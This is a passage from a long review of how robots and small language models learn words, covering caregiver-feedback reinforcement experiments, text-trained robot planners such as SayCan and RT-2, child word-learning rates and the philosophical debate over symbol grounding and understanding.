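*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports on a model that learned from dialogue and then from rewards inspired by child development. Its best version scored 56% on the grammar pairs, against 72% for the baseline, but was better at tracking which objects were in which box. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development for Contingent Multi-Turn Interaction* (2025), a larger model taught a small one to give more relevant replies. The teaching was judged by the small model's own conversation, which Charpentier and colleagues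 report became more grammatical and cohesive. A teacher may therefore change how a small model talks without changing its scores on sentence pairs.

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, September 2026) found the same split with feedback taken from real parents. Parents rarely correct grammar outright, but they do say "huh?" or "okay", stay on the child's topic, sound delighted, or reuse the child's sentence pattern, as when a child says "I eat" and a parent answers "Mommy eats too". Families give all these kinds of feedback at once, which makes their effects hard to separate by observation, but a language model can receive them one at a time.

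Liu and colleagues first trained small models on 0.1, 1 or 10 million words of adults' speech to children. They then scored the parents' replies in a large collection of recorded conversations for each kind of feedback, and trained a separate network for each kind to predict the score from the child's utterance alone. These networks took the place of the parent. The small model produced sentences, received the predicted score as a reward, and was trained to increase that reward. Separate software judged whether the sentences it produced after this training were grammatical.

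| Feedback | Change after 1 million words | Change after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Asks for clarification ("huh?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledges ("okay") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Responds warmly ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes in the probability that a sentence is grammatical, compared with the same model before any feedback. The gains from "okay" could be due to chance. Results from the smallest amount of text were too erratic to use.

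Parents are more likely to reuse a child's sentence pattern when it is correct, so a model rewarded for this response drifts towards correct patterns. Rewarding replies that stay close to the child's meaning may do the opposite, because parents often correct a mistake while keeping the message. If a child says "he a lion", a parent might reply "yes, he's a lion", which is close in meaning and so gives the faulty sentence a high score. The model trained with this reward produced sentences of this kind, including "he a lion".

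None of the five kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on the grammar pairs. To check the method, Liu and colleagues also tried an idealised reward that directly marked sentences as grammatical or not, and it raised the scores. But the network that produced this reward had learned from the same sets of sentence pairs, an advantage parents don't have. The other rewards may have taught the models to avoid certain mistakes in their own sentences without teaching them a general rule. Liu and colleagues also note that the tests overlap only partly with the mistakes children make.

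The models also received much less information than a child gets from the same conversation, because each reward was a single number and the models never received the parent's words. A child who says "I eat" and hears "Mommy eats too" gets a new sentence with a different verb ending, on a topic that already interests the child. Turing's remark that rewards alone carry very little information applies here. The study is good evidence that some parental reactions contain usable information about grammar, but it probably understates how much a child can learn from conversation.

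### Robots that get their language from text

Meanwhile, other researchers were connecting robots to models that had already learned language from text. At first the model only planned the robot's actions. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) described SayCan, in which Google's language model PaLM chose among skills that a wheeled robot with one arm already had. Because a language model alone may propose steps that make no sense in the robot's surroundings, SayCan multiplied the model's estimate that a skill would be a useful next step by a separate estimate, learned from practice, that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position.

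As an invented example, suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and the model rates "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. With no sponge in view, the chance of success is 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying each rating by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds that step to the text and repeats the calculation. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84% and carried it out for 74%.

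PaLM chose its steps without images of the kitchen. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) turned camera images into lists of numbers like those the model uses for words, and placed them among the words of the instruction. The model could then revise its plan when the scene changed, for instance when someone knocked an object out of place. It still wrote its plan as text, and separate programs moved the arm.

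*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed that last division. It writes each small movement as eight whole numbers, which cover the change in the hand's position and angle, the grip, and whether to stop, so the model can process movements as another kind of text. The researchers trained it on pictures and writing from the web along with recordings of robots at work. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, though nobody had recorded a robot obeying such a command. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. Like SIMA 2 in its virtual worlds, RT-2 learned language before it learned to act.

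### What remains of the case for teaching like a child

Nobody who only wants a robot to follow instructions would now start with a machine that knows no words. Tinker and colleagues' robot could follow 180 commands made from 17 words, and Rosie needed a grammar and a dictionary from its designers. A robot with a text-trained model can take an instruction in ordinary English, including one that its makers did not foresee. Robots that learn language like a child are no longer the most capable, and better curricula or tutors are unlikely to close the gap soon. Supporters of this approach also claim that it needs less data and that its machines help to explain how children learn language. Neither claim follows from the other, and a robot's success at following instructions is little evidence for or against either.

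The claim about data is based on a real difference in how many words children and language models learn from. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, while developers routinely train even openly available models on trillions. How much of this gap needs explaining depends on the ability being tested. BabyLM's entrants, which had no body and were trained on 100 million words, came close to a far larger model on pairs of sentences that test grammar, but fell much further behind it on broader tests of understanding.

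Frank looked at how children's learning speeds up. He used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the probability $P$ that a child says a given word depends on the child's age $t$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\xi+\kappa\log\frac{t}{a_0}+\log H-\delta$$

Here $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency, $\delta$ the difficulty of the word, $a_0$ a reference age and $H$ a constant for waking hours. The key parameter is $\kappa$. If it is 1, each hour of listening counts as much as any other, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says the word. Odds of 1 to 1,000 at twelve months would become 1 to 500 at two years. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With a $\kappa$ of 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2,048, so the same odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 2 to 1.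 A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while the same child a few years later may repeat "ibex" the day after a zoo trip.

Frank then trained language models on between 0.5 million and 24 million words of speech to children. Their equivalent of $\kappa$ stayed near 1, so they did not get better at learning as they trained. This supports the programme's suspicion that children do something other than read more text, but it does not show that the difference is the body or the tutor. The formula contains the child's age, so anything that improves with age will raise $\kappa$, including memory, speed of hearing and the ability to pronounce words. Frank explains the difference by this kind of maturation and by children's use of words they already know to work out new ones. He doubts that simpler or better-ordered input is responsible, but leaves open a role for richer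 interaction with parents.

The programme's own machines have needed either a lot of practice or carefully chosen language. Hill and colleagues' agent could learn a name from one exposure, but only after a billion training steps, and Tinker and colleagues' robot practised for 60,000 trials. ANNABELL's 8,900 words were few, but its teacher chose every one of them to suit the questions. The most relevant result is that curiosity halved the practice a robot needed, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the difference. Showing that a body reduces the number of words a learner needs would take a similar comparison, in which learners with and without a body get the same language and the same test, at a scale well beyond 17 words. Even a large saving might interest psychologists more than engineers, because text is cheap and a robot's time is expensive.

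To explain how children learn language, a model has to predict something about them that simpler measures miss. Language models have done poorly at this. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which such models learn words helps predict the age at which children learn them. The models' order added nothing useful to a prediction based on each word's frequency, concreteness and class. In a separate analysis of 20 children, models trained on a child's own surroundings were slightly better than chance at predicting which words that child could say, but a count of how often each word occurred did better. The strongest case among the robots is iCub's posture experiment, which led to the prediction that toddlers would fail to learn a name if they sat down or stood up at the wrong moment. Toddlers did fail in this way, though distraction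 could also explain it.

Defenders of the approach have made two main replies. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) argues that a working model is a theory that has to specify every step from the sound reaching the ear to the language learned, and that it can show whether a proposed way of learning would work at all. Räsänen asks only for the smallest set of principles that gives a similar result, not for a simulation of a whole child. The models he favours start without words or phonemes and learn from recorded speech by predicting what comes next, or by predicting sights from sounds. His argument is a good reason to build models of children, but it applies to networks that listen and watch as much as to robots.

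Chen Yu, the psychologist who put eye trackers on toddlers and their parents, argues that having a body helps children learn. Oppenheimer quotes him as saying that children learn efficiently because "our actions and interactions help create the right information to learn from." When Yu recorded his own children's view, he found that they often couldn't see the things he was pointing at. If he is right, a recording of speech and pictures leaves out part of what makes a child's input learnable, which would explain Lin and colleagues' poor results. A bad learning method could explain them equally well. Yu also contrasts children with systems that need thousands of labelled pictures of cars, but this argument is weaker because the head-camera network learned without labels.

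Yu's idea may now get a more direct test. He is one of the leaders of a new $30 million centre, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that will study robots living and working with people. He is responsible for a network of real settings that includes homes, cafes, a museum and residences for older people. Researchers there will track what people say and do and how people and robots adapt to each other, partly to find out whether the ways toddlers learn can help a robot learn from its surroundings.

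## Do these systems understand the words they produce?

Theodore Tinker saw what looks like genuine understanding in his curious robots, while his colleague Jun Tani was more cautious. They were judging the same machine and the same scores, so more tests of that kind would not settle the question. The answer depends on what it takes to understand a word, which philosophers and roboticists have disagreed about for decades.

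### The man in the room

*Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), discusses a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and that he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story doesn't say so. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story.

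Searle imagines being locked in a room and handed sheets of Chinese, which he cannot read, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He follows the rules and passes symbols back out. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding because it doesn't produce intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. Searle knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but he doesn't know what any of the Chinese symbols refer to.

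One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only a part, and that the whole room understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, notes that even if the man understands nothing, it does not follow that the whole system understands nothing. He reads the argument as a challenge to explain how a system could understand when the part that handles the symbols does not.

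The reply that matters most for developmental robotics is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, and let it perceive and act on things. Searle says that this concedes his main point, because it adds a connection with the world to the handling of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms, but he knows neither fact and is still just matching shapes.

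Searle's answer applies to every robot in this programme that runs on an ordinary computer. A camera sends numbers to a program, which calculates other numbers and sends them to the motors. With enough time and paper, a person could do the calculations that Sugita and Tani's robot used to turn "push red" into a movement, without learning that a red object was involved. Searle thinks the same objection holds if the program imitates a network of brain cells. In his example, a man turns valves on water pipes instead of handling symbols, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and Searle concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

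Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as machines. He believes that understanding comes from the physical powers of the brain, and he leaves open whether some other material could have the same powers. If a robot behaved just like a person, he would think it reasonable to credit it with a mind until he found out that a program explained its behaviour. He argues that a program is not enough for understanding, but he offers no way to detect the powers that are needed and little guidance on how to build a machine that has them.

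### From horses to zebras

Harnad accepted that symbols cannot supply their own meaning, but thought a robot's symbols could have meaning if they were based on something other than symbols. He thought adding a camera to a finished symbolic program would not be enough, because finding the things that words refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition.

Harnad's proposal has three layers. The lowest holds internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing copies, a system can tell whether two sights differ and by how much. This is not enough to recognise a horse, because the copies blend into one another and there are far too many. The next layer keeps only the features that separate horses from things one might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features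 from feedback about the correct names. The top layer combines names, so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "horse with stripes".

Harnad thought that a system that reliably names horses is only labelling them, and does not mean anything by the word until it can combine its names into statements such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes". By this measure AIBO's word "ball" falls short because it only labels a set of stored pictures. Cangelosi and Riga's simulated robot came closer by learning "carry" from words it already had, though its definitions only ever joined two actions.

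He proposed two tests of a whole system. Its symbols must combine according to systematic rules, and it must be able to tell apart, identify and describe everything they refer to. If it can do both on the scale of a human life, he says, its meanings belong to the system and do not depend on an interpreter. This would still not guarantee subjective meaning, he adds, but nobody can hope to get closer. A robot with 17 words is far short of the scale of a human life.

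Harnad later argued that the Chinese room argument would not apply to such a robot, because the man could do all its calculations but not its sensing, which is not a calculation. Searle found this ad hoc because Harnad had not derived it from any account of how brains cause thought. Harnad's reply also relies heavily on a small part of the machine. Once the camera has turned light into numbers, everything the robot learns about horses happens in calculations that the man could do.

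It is also unclear how much of a vocabulary can be built from grounded words. Steels gives "serendipity" and "holy water" as examples of words that perception could not ground, since holy water looks like any other water. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi says the part of the problem that most needs research is how to get from words tied to things to words tied to other words.

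### No meaning from the designer

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) turned Harnad's question into a strict requirement, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. A machine must work out the meanings of its symbols by itself. Its designers may not build any meanings in, and nobody who already has a language may supply them from outside. The machine may have sensors, motors, memory and ways of learning, provided that none of these already contains meaning. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions and found that all of them violated the condition.

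| Proposal | How it works | Where outside meaning gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad's learned categories | A network learns to pick out horses | People choose the examples and supply the right answers |
| CLARION, a cognitive architecture | The program learns from rewards which actions reach its goals | The programmer sets the goals and the rewards |
| Billard and Dautenhahn's simulated robots | Eight learners imitate a ninth, which knows the whole vocabulary | The ninth robot starts out with a language |
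| Kismet, an expressive robot head at MIT | A trainer shows a green object, says "green", then hides it until the robot asks for it | The trainer already knows what "green" means |

Taddeo and Floridi also object to networks that learn without being given right answers, because these need built-in biases to find useful groups and a person to check whether the groups make sense. Letting robots evolve doesn't help, because the programmer decides which of them count as fit. They also suspect that, because Kismet forms no general categories, it would treat "green" as the name of a single object, much as a black dog might be called Blackie.

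A child would fail this test too, because evolution gives children biases about what to notice, and adults who already speak a language give them the words. Taddeo and Floridi recognise this difficulty, but answer that we may take an inborn disposition, an existing language and a community of speakers for granted with a child and not with a machine. This is fair if the question is how meaning could arise where there was none, since building a machine that gets its meanings from people would not explain that. But if the question is whether a particular robot understands "ball", it seems odd to disqualify the robot for learning the word as children do.

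Müller thinks no system could meet the condition. He argues that using a word means using it rightly or wrongly, and nothing can be right or wrong for a system without goals. But the condition excludes goals supplied by designers or trainers, and a new machine has no other source of goals. He tests this argument on the solution Taddeo and Floridi later proposed, in which a symbol's first meaning is the internal state that goes with an action, such as following a wall. They say their machine has no goals. Müller replies that it then has no more meanings than a sunflower turning towards the light, which they agree has none.

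### The colour game

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) agreed with much of this criticism and claimed to have answered it. He counted a symbol as grounded if its user has a method for deciding whether the symbol fits a given object. By that definition, a robot called Shakey already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s, when it could obey an order to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and written it into the code, so the meaning came from them.

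Steels says the same about robots that learn from a tutor, and names Deb Roy's as the most impressive of them. The robot finds its own way of recognising things, but a person arranges the scene, picks the examples and supplies the words of an existing language. Steels doubts that this approach will ever solve Harnad's problem. This is surprising because in his 2001 paper he used the role of the human teacher, or mediator, to explain how children learn words so fast. The two claims are compatible, since one is about how quickly a learner picks up a language and the other is about where meanings come from. Together they imply that his own lessons with AIBO were a good way to teach words but did not solve Harnad's problem.

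In the experiment he offers as a solution, humanoid robots walk up to a table of colour samples. One of them, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits only that sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that colours lie on a scale from 0 to 100 and the table holds samples at 10, 60 and 75. A robot with one category for everything between 50 and 80 cannot distinguish the sample at 75 from the one at 60, so it creates a new category centred on 75 and adjusts the boundary later.

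If the speaker has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The other robot guesses which sample the word refers to by pointing at it, and the game succeeds if the guess is right. The robots then adjust the links between words and categories with the same kind of scoring that Steels described for AIBO. Twenty agents took turns in the same robot bodies, and their words and categories gradually converged until nearly every game succeeded. Agents that only had to tell colours apart, without talking about them, also succeeded, but their categories differed much more from one another.

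Steels takes the robots' near-total success as his objective test. Without shared categories and words, which nobody had given them, they would succeed only by chance. Searle demands brain-like powers, and Steels answers that some things have no material explanation. He gives the example of money, which works through agreements and trust, so the euro could replace the franc overnight and everything carried on.

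Müller is not persuaded and asks for whom the games are a success, since the researchers defined success and chose the settings that produced it. He says the robots imitate part of what language does, but "a model of lactation does not produce milk". The researchers also wrote the game's script, which tells the robots to stand at a table, attend to the same samples and point. In the discussion after Steels's talk, Deb Roy asked him what was innate and what was learned. Steels answered that the basic machinery was innate, such as a memory that links words and meanings in both directions.

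The experiment does show that a group can arrive at shared colour words that no person designed. This result concerns how languages begin, whereas most of the systems in this programme were built to learn a language that already exists. Anyone learning English has to take over words and categories that other people made, so by Steels's standard no human or robot could solve the problem by learning English.

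### Four standards of understanding

The participants in this argument often seem to contradict one another when they are asking for different things.

| Standard | What it takes to understand a word | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Right behaviour | Using the word and responding to it as a competent speaker would | Turing, whose imitation game judges a machine by its replies |
| Link to perception | Recognising through the senses the things the word refers to | Harnad in 1990, who also asks for behaviour on a human scale |
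| Own ends | Using the word for something that matters to the user | Müller, who thinks goals are necessary; Ezequiel Di Paolo, who asks for something like a life |
| Felt experience | Being aware of what the word means | Harnad in later writings, who thinks meaning must be felt as well as grounded |

Searle's position is the hardest to place. The man in the room behaves perfectly, and the man in the robot also has a camera. Searle holds that neither understands Chinese, so he rejects the first two standards. He requires a brain or something with equivalent powers. But his argument relies on the man himself noticing that he has no idea what the Chinese means, which puts Searle closest to the last row.

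The robot in the Beijing "kindergarten" that says "It hurts!" shows how much standards for understanding differ. Its sense of touch triggers the words, and they fit the situation, but there is no sign that the pressure matters to the robot or that it feels anything.

Müller divides the question into an easy problem and a hard one, as the philosopher David Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain what meaning does and reproduce it in machines that behave accordingly. The hard problem is how anything physical comes to mean something, which he thinks cannot be separated from conscious experience. He advises researchers to work on the easy one, which is sensible for people who build robots but leaves the fourth standard without a test. The systems below can therefore be compared only on the other three.

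*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) similarly distinguishes two grounding problems. Harnad's concerns how a symbol connects to physical things. The wider one is how a symbol can be about something for the agent itself, without relying on a human interpreter for its meaning, and the paper looks for an answer in living organisms.

### The systems compared

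The table shows where each system's link between words and things came from, whether the system could handle new combinations of words, and whether it had anything to gain by speaking.

| System | Source of the link | New combinations | What speaking gains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELL, in the robot Toco | Its own learning, from objects a person held up and described | "Red ball" for an apple, reported without a score | Nothing |
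| AIBO | A tutor's naming and correction | Single words only | Nothing, since a script makes it speak |
| Steels's colour-naming robots | Their own categories and invented words | Single words only | Success in a game that researchers designed |
| Kismet | A trainer's naming | Single words only | An object it is looking for |
| Sugita and Tani's robot | Sentences and movements that researchers paired | Yes, all four held-out sentences | It only obeys |
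| The iCub that said "no" | Participants' words and researchers' choice of its likes | Single words only | Nothing, since "no" could not stop anyone |
| ANNABELL | None, since its words lead only to other words | Yes, within taught patterns | Nothing outside its lessons |
| Rosie | An instructor's examples and designers' measurements | Yes, often after one or two examples | Information it needs for a task |
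| Taniguchi and colleagues' iCub | Its own learning, with a pretrained image network | Yes, in twelve new commands | Nothing |
| ANNABELL on NAO | A pretrained classifier | Yes, in sentences like the lessons | Nothing |
| Henry and Kennington's robot | Its own categories, from a pretrained image network | Not tested | It does not speak |
| IMAGINE | A tutor program's descriptions | Yes, for most held-out descriptions | It sets itself goals in words but speaks to nobody |
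| Tinker and colleagues' robot | A tutor program's commands and descriptions | Yes, 85% of untrained commands | It only obeys |
| The head-camera network | Its own learning, from one child's recordings | Not tested | It does not speak |

Judged by behaviour, several of these systems do well within a tiny vocabulary. Their success with sentences held out of training is the best evidence in the programme that a word like "push" makes its own contribution to what a robot does. But Turing and Harnad both asked for competence that isn't limited to a fixed list of topics, and no system in the table comes close.

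The systems in the table divide differently if the standard is perception. ANNABELL fails, and the version on NAO passes only with the help of its classifier. The systems that learned the link between words and perception themselves have a better claim, although two of them owed much of their visual ability to pretrained image networks. Henry and Kennington's robot follows the order in Harnad's scheme, with categories before words, but its designers left learning names from a person for later work.

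Of these systems, only Kismet and Rosie gain anything by addressing a person. Kismet's program has variables called drives, such as its level of engagement with its surroundings, and acts to keep them within set limits. Kismet can also ask for an object that its trainer has hidden. Rosie's questions are more than sounds produced on cue, because it acts on the answers, but the task is the instructor's and Rosie loses nothing if nobody replies.

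It does not seem right to dismiss these purposes because designers put them there, since evolution put hunger into babies and we don't dismiss a baby's cry for milk for that reason. Müller reports a stronger objection from Di Paolo, that artificial systems have no desires because they have no life, and in particular no precarious life that could end. A baby that goes without milk will die, but when one of Kismet's drives leaves its limits, the program acts to bring a number back within range.

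### The octopus and the vector

Text-trained models present the opposite case. They use language far better than any robot in the table, but many of them learned it without sensors or a body.

The best-known argument that they do not comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends by it, and they argue that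 a learner exposed only to expressions cannot discover that link.

The bear example has not held up as a prediction about behaviour. A text-trained model can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both, whereas the octopus had only the conversations of two castaways to learn from. But good advice does not refute Bender and Koller's main claim, which is about meaning, and they would say that the model had simply read more than the octopus.

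In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a long conversation with GPT-4, Harnad keeps to his earlier position and denies that ChatGPT understands, because nothing connects its words directly to what they refer to. He also admits that its abilities surprised him and that nobody fully understands them. In the conversation, he says that if words looked like the things they name, there would be no grounding problem, because resemblance would tie each word to its object. But he thinks neither language nor computing could work with such symbols, so language cannot exist without the problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (August 2026) still agrees with Harnad and holds that text is as ungrounded as any other symbol. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues instead that meanings may well be grounded in other symbols.

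The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give the most detailed reply to Harnad in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Models trained on text process lists of numbers called vectors, and the paper asks whether these vectors can refer to things like dogs and rainstorms or only to patterns in text. It gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. First, the state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

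Text can meet the first condition, they argue, because the people who wrote it live in the world, which shapes what they write. Most people's knowledge of quarks and ancient cities also comes through other people's words. The second condition is harder to meet. A model that learns only to predict the next word succeeds by matching text, whether or not the text is true. But developers usually train a chatbot further to give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. This training preserves internal states partly because they track the facts. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in some narrow domains. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that represent the board, and changing those states changes the moves it predicts.

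One can apply the same conditions to the robots. Training adjusted Sugita and Tani's network until "red" led the arm to the red object, so whatever in the network responds to "red" was kept because it tracked something on the table. ANNABELL is a doubtful case. Its teacher rewarded the steps that led to a target sentence, and the rewards would have been the same if every sentence about the girl's family had been false. Many of those sentences were invented.

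Readers of the philosophers' blog post on the paper objected that this is too weak a condition. One, Wolfgang Stegemann, wrote that a thermometer's reading tracks the temperature although the thermometer understands nothing, and that a more complicated chain of causes does not change this. Another, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept part of this, because they say that a system whose states are about something need not understand language or have a mind. They also want any theory of content to explain how a state can be mistaken, not just correlated with something. That requirement excludes some systems, but a badly tuned controller can arguably be mistaken too. Their argument gives good grounds for denying that a chatbot's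 words are meaningless, but it was not meant to show that the chatbot understands them.

### Is a body necessary, sufficient or neither?

Henry and Kennington think a physical body is very likely a prerequisite for grounding symbols, and so for acquiring language, because children learn in a physical world whose regularities organise what they see and do. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer. In their view, a chatbot can meet the conditions for reference without one, and connecting a language model to a robot to turn commands into movements does not by itself help the model's words refer. ANNABELL on NAO comes close to this second case, because the network only called up recorded movements by name.

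Newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from pictures, language, and the robot's own posture and movements together, as RT-2 had begun to do. Some of their internal states therefore survive training because they help the robot achieve a result in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière now consider these the most interesting embodied systems. They add that the contents of such states may not match human concepts at all, which would make it hard to say whether the robot's "cup" means what a person's "cup" does.

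The argument that understanding requires a body confuses two things a body provides, a view of the world and the ability to act on it. In the discussion after Steels's talk, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro said that people could play the colour game sitting around a table, and asked what a body had to do with it. Steels answered that they would still need eyes and a way to point, and that expressions like "your left" exist only because speakers look at the world from different places. His answer suggests that some words require senses and others require a position in space, while the ability to move things matters mostly for words like "push". The head-camera network is consistent with this, since it learned many nouns from a child's view of the world without being able to act.

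A learner that has to recognise balls needs some kind of sense, or a great deal of text written by people who have senses, but it does not need arms. It is easier to show that a body is not enough, since the robot Cog had a body but no language. Searle's thought experiment about a man inside a robot leads to the same conclusion, for those who accept it.

A body might matter most to those who think that understanding requires goals of one's own, because a body can run down or break, which gives a robot a reason to talk. A robot that had to ask for its charger, and would shut down permanently if nobody understood, would have more at stake in its words than Kismet has in the word "green". No robot in the table was built that way.
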